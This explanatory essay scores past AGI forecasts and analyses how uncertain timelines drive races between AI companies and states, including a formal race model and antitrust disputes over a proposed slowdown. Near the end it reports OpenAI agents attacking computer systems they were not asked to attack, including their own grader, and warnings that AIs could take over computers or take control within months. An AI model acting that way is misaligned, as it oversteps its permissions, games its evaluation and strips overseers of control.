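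Some of the milestones in the 2016 survey can now be checked, and they show that researchers underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in robotics. Researchers expected AI to write a high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it passably at the end of 2022. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

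The December 2024 survey, published in 2026, contained a much larger miss. Todd reports that its more than 1,000 respondents had all published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than two years after the survey. Even if that solution fails its long validation, the Riemann hypothesis is also a Millennium Prize problem.

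### Metaculus and the superforecasters

Anyone can post a forecast on the website Metaculus and change it at any time, so readers can follow opinion between surveys. In one question, users forecast when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, the system must pass a difficult version of the Turing test, show expert knowledge in many fields and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the community's forecast had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

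Since then the date has moved much less. In February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and by July Metaculus gave November 2030. The date for an easier question about "weakly general" AI has moved later instead. In 2023 the community expected such a system by 2026, but by July 2026 it expected one in September 2027. Delays in carrying out the required tests might explain some of that shift.

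Superforecasters have expected slower AI progress than AI specialists have. In a 2022 tournament that Sarma and colleagues cite as an example of persistent disagreement, superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

Forecasters in that tournament also estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the AI specialists at 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard.

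Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and wars, because most years resemble the one before, but badly for a quantity that doubles every few months. Predicting when AGI will arrive isn't obviously like predicting such a quantity, so superforecasters could be wrong about benchmarks because of this method and still be right about AGI.

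The two groups also disagreed about the pace of research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether, in the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it earlier did in six. The median expert in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. That would be triple the earlier pace, which is the top of the range that METR found plausible for Anthropic in late 2026. The 8% estimate looks low, although nobody can score the forecast yet.

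Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, repeating some to see how answers change. This should provide a better comparison over time.

### Eighteen months of short-range forecasts

In October 2026 Todd scored many forecasts made since early 2025, including his own from that panel. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts less so. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

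| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
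| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd forecast higher benchmark scores than most other people did, but his forecasts were still too low. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027.

He identifies two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He therefore often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On an exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes about as long as going from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%.

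Some forecasts may turn out too high rather than too low, such as Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year at the end of 2026. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. That success supports sceptics who say that the wider economy changes slowly, however well AI performs on tests.

The misses in the table are less independent than they look. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons, and improved products, which brought in more revenue. A forecaster who underestimated reasoning models would therefore have underestimated progress on nearly every row. A forecaster equally likely to overestimate or underestimate progress on each of five unrelated questions would underestimate it on all five about 3% of the time, but if a single cause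 decided all five, this would happen half the time.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because it contains many dates and numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened and measured the pace of progress, where 1 means AI kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June, but it didn't reach $500 billion until October. The rise took six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace.

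Other measures came closer. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted, largely because the authors had decided they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, but the result depended on how they averaged. Combining the scores by category gave 58–66%, while weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. Revenue was one reason to raise it. Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company an annual revenue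 rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that by November, AI was speeding up research as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. The same measure had been behind schedule in February. Some of the change may come from METR's access to Anthropic's data, since the February figure had rested on Lifland and colleagues' own guesses.

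A pace of 70–90% is impressive for a scenario that many people had dismissed as science fiction. But the forecasters graded themselves, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations do this kind of grading. More importantly, the scenario's boldest predictions are for 2027. Its account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends, so a good score for those years gives limited support to the prediction that AI will take over AI research.

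In 2021, before co-writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of the next five years of AI. Scott Alexander praises it highly in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, though he also co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander's list of misses includes two events that came sooner than Kokotajlo expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. Kokotajlo also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

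### Company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025 at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, though it calls the matter somewhat complicated. It also calls the share of code a poor measure, because AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code when staff said it made them only 20–40% faster.

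Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, along with Amodei's 90% forecast and a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true.

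The verdict on Altman shows how much a forecast's grade depends on the grader. *AI 2027* predicted that AIs in 2025 would function more like employees, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that passage fairly accurate. Altman's claim was similar enough that most readers would expect it to get the same grade.

AI Forecast Ledger also lists as a miss a 2016 prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. He said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The website scores this by employment, and the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't measure how well AI could read a scan in 2021, the technical half of his claim.

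Todd thinks people would have done pretty well by assuming that anything a company leader promised within six months would take six to eighteen months. This rule is useful for correcting a biased source, but he worked it out after the fact, from a period of fast progress. Musk's prediction is almost a year overdue.

The most important of these forecasts is still open. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone for weeks. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance and proposed counting the prediction as failed if AI clearly can't do almost all AI research without human help by the start of July 2027.

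That sceptical essay also got forecasts wrong. It extended METR's trend to predict a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. The best models far exceeded the predicted 50% horizon and reached the 80% one in April. The essay also sketched a schedule that would have to hold for Anthropic to be right, with research engineers working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026 and almost three times as fast by June. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up in coding in April, which would be ahead of that schedule, but in August Kokotajlo estimated only a twofold speed-up, which would be behind it.

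### Kokotajlo's changing dates

Kokotajlo has published enough forecasts to show how one person's dates respond to news:

| When he made the forecast | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | AGI | end of 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | end of 2028 |
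| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | likely in 2027 |

Over eight months, he moved his date for AGI almost three years later. Over a roughly equal period after that, he moved his date for an Automated Coder about two years earlier, and METR's assessment of Anthropic led him to bring his SAR date forward too. Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier that autumn. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

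A critic could say that someone who moves a date back and then forward again never knew much. Reversals alone don't prove this. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much a forecaster who responds correctly to news should change their mind. Take the probability of some event, square each change in it, and add up the squares until the answer is known. On average the total should be

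p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the first forecast. If the first forecast is 30%, the average total is 0.21. This is easy to check for news that arrives all at once. Three times in ten the forecast jumps from 30% to 100%, a squared change of 0.49, and seven times in ten it falls to zero, a squared change of 0.09. The average of these is 0.21.

If a forecaster moves from 30% to 15%, 45%, 60% and then 100%, the squared changes add up to about 0.30, which is unremarkable for one question. If they move from 30% to 60%, 20%, 60%, 20% and then zero, the total is 0.61. A forecaster who did that on many questions would be overreacting to news. Nobody can apply this test to Kokotajlo's AGI dates until AGI arrives or the dates pass. The test also requires probabilities for a fixed event, which are more informative than a series of medians for different milestones.

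His revisions show that he was right to be unsure. According to Lifland and colleagues, his 80% range for an Automated Coder in August 2026 ran from January 2027 to April 2030, so it still included both of the later medians he had given that year. Readers who remembered only "2027" or "2030" took his forecast to be much more confident than it was.

### From past errors to an AGI date

The direction of a forecaster's past errors can show whether to shift the next date, and their size can show how wide a range to give. Suppose one forecaster's dates for five milestones were too late by 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 years. Their next date should probably be about two and a half years earlier. Suppose another forecaster was 6 years too late, 7 too early, 5 too early, 6 too late and exactly right. Those errors average zero, so this forecaster has no reason to move the central date but should give a much wider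 range.

Forecasts of AI in mathematics and programming since 2025 seem to have been mostly too late, but the longer history seems to show errors in both directions. Simon's forecast for chess was thirty years too early, and researchers' 2024 forecast for a Millennium problem was almost thirty years too late. Forecasters should therefore move their dates for mathematical and programming abilities earlier, but allow for large errors either way.

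Most people have made too few forecasts to show whether their ranges are wide enough. Three of Todd's five forecasts landed inside his ranges, and the other two were much too slow. If the ranges were meant to hold the right answer 80% of the time, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have about a 26% chance of missing at least two out of five, so the result is compatible with both good calibration and overconfidence.

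Inferring a date for AGI from these abilities is harder. Someone in 2025 might have expected AI to master research mathematics in 2035 and to learn on the job, as an employee does, in 2040. If AGI needs both, that forecast puts it in 2040. When the mathematics comes nine years early, the AGI date stays the same unless the surprise is also a reason to expect faster progress in learning on the job. How much the date should move depends on whether one cause drives both abilities. A forecaster who thinks that general improvements in AI drive both should move it a lot, but Sutton or LeCun, who think that LLMs lack something essential, can consistently move it very little.

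The laundry forecast gives that caution some support, since progress in language didn't bring similar progress in robotics. But sceptics can use this defence only if they say in advance which abilities won't improve. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would solve problems like these, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Marcus's dismissal was a forecast about ability, and it failed within about 14 months.

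### Which forecasts get scored

The verdict on past AI forecasts can depend heavily on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger records "the loudest public predictions", and its success rate of one in five fits the view that AI is overhyped. Todd's comparison, which relies largely on questions a panel answered before the results were known, gives the opposite impression for roughly the same period. Both can be accurate, because forecasts of slow, steady improvement don't make headlines and the loudest predictions therefore tend to be extreme.

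Selecting forecasts because they came true is just as misleading. If a thousand commentators each make a bold prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right and seem prescient. Schmidt's forecast about mathematics was right, but one success doesn't show whether he has a better method than the people who were wrong. Kokotajlo's two scenarios are stronger evidence, because each contained many predictions and the second was published before anyone had finished grading the first.

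The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasts appear. People write forecasting questions about things they can measure, and AI has advanced fastest at work that a computer can check. If panels had asked in 2025 when AI would design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful, or manage a patient's treatment for six months, the forecasts might seem to have underestimated progress less. A fairer assessment would fix a broad list of questions in advance, include the work that sceptics care about, and count every forecast, even those that nobody quoted.

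Several rival forecasts can be checked in the second half of 2027. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" can be tested in July, and the Metaculus date for weakly general AI is in September. Kokotajlo and his colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of the year, and the bet between Marcus and Brundage will also be decided by then.

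## How uncertain timelines feed competition between companies and states

People act on AGI forecasts long before anyone can check them, and their actions can change the date. An investor who believes that AGI may arrive in 2028 can pay for data centres that make this more likely, but a government with the same belief can make it less likely by restricting the research. Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity. They note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment and slow it down.

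### How a forecast can start a race

The argument that uncertain timelines feed competition has five steps:

1. The leaders of a company or country come to believe that AGI might arrive soon, and that whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. They therefore expect coming second to be very costly.
3. They spend more on chips, data centres and researchers.
4. They cut safety work that would delay them, such as long tests before a release.
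5. Their rivals see the spending and the haste, conclude that AGI must be near, and do the same.

The initial belief can be fairly weak. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and both think there is a 20% chance that it will arrive within five years. They expect it to be worth $3 trillion to the company that gets there first and $500 billion to the other. One of them can spend an extra $50 billion to raise its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is

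20% × (70% − 50%) × ($3,000 billion − $500 billion) = $100 billion

which is twice the cost. The spending would be worthwhile at any probability of AGI above 10%. But if coming first were worth only $250 billion more than coming second, the company could at best break even, and only if AGI were certain.

The rival can make the same calculation. If both believe in the 20% chance, one company's expected profit, in billions of dollars, is:

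| | Rival doesn't spend | Rival spends |
|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't spend | 350 | 250 |
| Company spends | 400 | 300 |

Each company does better by spending, whether or not its rival spends. Both therefore spend, and each expects $300 billion instead of the $350 billion it would expect if neither spent, with the same 50% chance of coming first.

In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a greater risk in preparing for superintelligence to arrive in five years when it was possible in three.

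The belief that AGI is near can also grow without any new evidence about AI. Suppose the rival had given AGI only a 5% chance, too low to justify the spending. It then sees the company spend $50 billion, which it thinks is three times as likely if the company has private evidence that AGI is near. The rival should raise its estimate to about 14%, enough to make it spend too. If the company had started at 12% and treats the rival's spending as equally strong evidence, its estimate rises to 29%. But the rival was only reacting to the company, so the company has learned nothing about AGI. This is the hardest part of the argument to document, because outsiders rarely find out what executives infer from each other's spending.

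### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

A short timeline makes safety work look like a bigger competitive disadvantage. A company that spends six months on extra tests can make up the time later if AGI is twenty years away, but those six months could decide who builds it first if a rival may be only a year from doing so. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this choice between safety and speed.

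In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

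Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and this costs 1/*n* for each unit of safety lost. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal:

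s × e ÷ µ = 1/n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
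| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger. Adding teams usually raises it. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, in which case extra teams make the race safer. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

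The most surprising result is that the race is always safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. If teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the safest position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

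In this model, a race is less dangerous if nobody knows the remaining steps, which is the sceptics' main premise. Better forecasts could make it more dangerous by showing companies how close their rivals are. METR's study of Anthropic may have had some of this effect, since it showed other companies that Anthropic was speeding up. But companies that want to agree on a slower pace need to know what the others are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

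The percentages aren't estimates of real risks. The model also contains no dates, so it can't show that short timelines cause races. It assumes that only one team can win, that cutting safety always saves time, and that teams can't make binding agreements. Real companies may lose customers if their AI is unsafe, which gives them a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

### Moore's law and the Fifth Generation

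Forecasts have changed what companies and governments do, and Moore's law is the best-documented case. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. The American industry's 1994 technology roadmap used Moore's law as its baseline, and Sarma and colleagues explain that this helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. However, AGI developers have no numerical target like the one Moore's law gave chip companies.

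Japan's Fifth Generation project shows that a forecast can set off spending even if it is wrong. In 1982 the Japanese trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that would reason, understand speech and translate between languages. The American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan could take the lead in computing.

Other countries responded to the announcement long before Japan had any results. American companies formed a joint research company, MCC. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. Britain launched the Alvey programme the same year, with £350 million from government and industry. In 1984 the United States changed its competition law so that courts had to judge joint research ventures more leniently. Ventures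 that had notified the government were liable only for the actual harm they caused, instead of three times that amount.

Japan spent about $400 million on its plan. Its researchers built working parallel computers, but by 1992 these couldn't do most of what the plan had promised, and ordinary machines had become faster and cheaper. The programmes elsewhere had several motives. DARPA already wanted self-driving vehicles and better battle management, and Japanese success in cars and memory chips had made American politicians nervous. The Japanese plan influenced the timing of these programmes and helped their supporters win funds, but some of the money would probably have gone to computing research anyway.

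Governments can also race against a rival whose capabilities they have greatly overestimated. In 1958 American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. By then the "missile gap" had become an election issue, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

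### Aschenbrenner's essay in Washington

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he extrapolated trends in effective compute and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected automated AI research to produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and thought superintelligence would give any country that had it a decisive military advantage. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets from China much better, and predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

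Ivanka Trump recommended Aschenbrenner's essay on social media in September 2024. That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI its leading recommendation. His forecast may have helped start a race, but these events don't establish that it did. The commission already had other reasons for wanting to compete with China, and might have made the same recommendation without the essay.

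*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, draws the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. It argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI because it expects China to see such a project as a bid for dominance and respond with cyberattacks or sabotage.

Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund, which was managing more than $1.5 billion within about a year, so his forecast became part of his business. But forecasts of early AGI also come from people who don't profit from them. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement to sign.

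### Leaders who forecast and raise money

Company leaders have the clearest conflict of interest. A chief executive who predicts AGI within two years gives investors a reason to pay for data centres now, and ambitious researchers a reason to join. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic has been warning about AI while preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Karpf, the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion a year and had made a profit in two consecutive quarters. Quartz describes a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as partly a positioning statement.

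A $30 trillion market would be roughly a quarter of the world economy. AI companies probably couldn't sell that much unless AI did a large part of the work that people are now paid to do. Investors who take the figure seriously are therefore betting on something close to AGI, even if the company also has many ordinary customers.

But leaders may make optimistic forecasts because of what they see inside their companies, and raise money for the same reason. Several of their recent predictions about measured AI abilities came true, although others came true late or not at all. Companies also have some reason for restraint when they first sell shares to the public, because American law's special protection for forward-looking statements doesn't cover those offerings. The incentive to raise money is a good reason to check leaders' forecasts against independent evidence, but it doesn't show that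 the forecasts are false.

Another objection is that companies now spend mainly because AI sells. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July 2026. If it tripled each year, it would reach $900 billion by the summer of 2028. A data centre can take about two years to build, so a company that expects such growth has to order chips and electricity long before it has the customers. This sales forecast alone could justify the biggest cloud companies' plans to spend several hundred billion dollars in 2026. These companies also use many of the same data centres for other services. In 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the risk of investing too little was much greater than that of investing too much, partly because Google could find other uses for the equipment.

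The objection is strong for much of the spending since 2025, but weaker for companies that have almost nothing to sell. Investors valued Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, at about $32 billion in April 2025, before it had a product. LeCun raised about $1 billion because investors thought he might find a missing step. These investors don't need to agree about the route to AGI, or even the date, as long as they think the potential payoff is big enough.

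### Evidence that competition shortens safety work

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days. People who knew about the tests blamed pressure to release models quickly, while OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. The same month, OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy that allows it to lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The policy requires OpenAI to announce any such change publicly and to keep its protections stricter than the competitor's.

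In a joint statement in July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies acknowledged an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

This is fairly good evidence that competition affects safety work. It is weaker evidence that AGI timelines are responsible, because ordinary competition for customers could have the same effect. Separating the two causes would require data from the companies on whether they hurry more when their leaders expect AGI sooner, even if sales and rival products stay the same.

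### Short timelines as a reason to slow down

Some people respond to the same forecasts by calling for a slowdown. After forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantially slower pace. They argue that companies are not on track to align such an AI, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If it had other goals and designed its own successors, people might be unable to correct the mistake. They also think China could probably steal the method used to train it.

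Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

AGI forecasts could turn out wrong because people acted on them. Lifland and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making their date conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments limit AI research in 2027 and the milestone comes in 2031, their forecast will be neither right nor wrong. Similarly, after programmers spent years fixing the date error known as the millennium bug, few computers failed on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about how many would have failed without the repairs.

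Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because of events as well as forecasts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak AI of the time. By September 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He says his view changed because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including the one that graded their performance. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take control of computers across the internet.

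He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. This is a small example of what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which companies copy each other's precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practices.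 He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

A company can copy a rival's restraint as well as its spending. But Altman's quick agreement to admit evaluators doesn't show that OpenAI would also delay a model if a rival did, because a delay is a much bigger sacrifice.

### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

In the payoff example, both companies would be better off if they agreed not to spend the extra $50 billion. Competition law makes such an agreement risky because it resembles price fixing, in which companies also gain by agreeing not to compete. Amodei therefore asked the American government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting the work.

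On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. The plaintiffs say this breaks section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, and they want an injunction and triple damages.

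The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and their complaint contains no leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance, and they use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't allege the safety concerns are fake. Huamani adds that they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

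A company can still slow down on its own, but in the payoff example, holding back while its rival spends lowers its expected profit from $300 billion to $250 billion. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid both the lost profit and the antitrust problem, but Congress would have to pass it.

Politicians have been unwilling to give the companies an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out. Law360 describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than Amodei's essay asked for. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also propose their own way to structure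 safety talks.

Suspicion of an agreed speed limit on AI development is reasonable, because it could protect whichever companies are already ahead. Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed one. But the suspicion applies most strongly to limits that companies set for themselves. Congress has changed competition law before, though to help companies do more research rather than less. It loosened the law in 1984 because it feared the United States would fall behind Japan.

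### The White House accord and China

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for later federal legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

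Under the accord, companies promise to check their work more carefully, but the promise is not legally binding. In the race model, teams give up voluntary safety measures when a rival gets close. Audits could still help, because a company may be more willing to keep its promise if it can see that others are keeping theirs.

Earlier that month, Huamani reports, Trump had rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". By November his position had softened, and Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

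Whether a rule meets that condition depends on how far ahead the United States is. If American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their usual pace, the American companies would lose six months of progress. A nine-month American lead would shrink to three months, but a four-month lead would leave China two months ahead. Nobody can measure the lead that precisely, so two officials who agree about the danger of AI could still disagree about the rule.

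The United States could probably recover from being two months behind if AGI is fifteen years away, but that lag could look unacceptable if AGI might be one year away and the winner's advantage would be permanent. A short timeline therefore makes people both more eager to slow down and more afraid of doing so alone.

According to Semafor, Amodei suggested in January 2026 that AI able to transform the world could be two years away, and argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. In November he still rejected a pause, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and the United States to keep its export controls on chips while negotiating with China on safety.

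Lifland and colleagues' warning about theft weakens the case for speed. If China can copy the training method soon after an American company develops it, the company's haste gains the United States very little time. Better security would then protect the lead more than faster research would, and also leave more time for safety work. It is also uncertain how much China is racing towards AGI, and governments can overestimate a rival, as happened with the missile gap. Amodei notes that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step that doesn't require either country to slow down.

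### "Speculative" as an argument against rules

Some advocates of regulation also charge that people call AGI timelines speculative because they don't want any rules. Industries have used doubt to resist regulation before. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product". By then the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong.

At least one person in AI policy has fairly clearly combined the two positions. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong because they relied on a rapid take-off to AGI, which hadn't happened. He also supported efforts to stop American states from making their own AI rules. Doubts about timelines can therefore be useful to opponents of regulation, though that may not be why Sacks had them, and he was right that no such take-off had happened by then.

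Many sceptics want rules for AI. In 2023, for example, Gary Marcus asked the US Senate for a new agency to regulate it. Unreliable AI can give bad medical advice or write insecure code without being anywhere near AGI. People can also misuse early dates for AGI, and the administration accuses the leading companies of this when it complains about "moat-digging".

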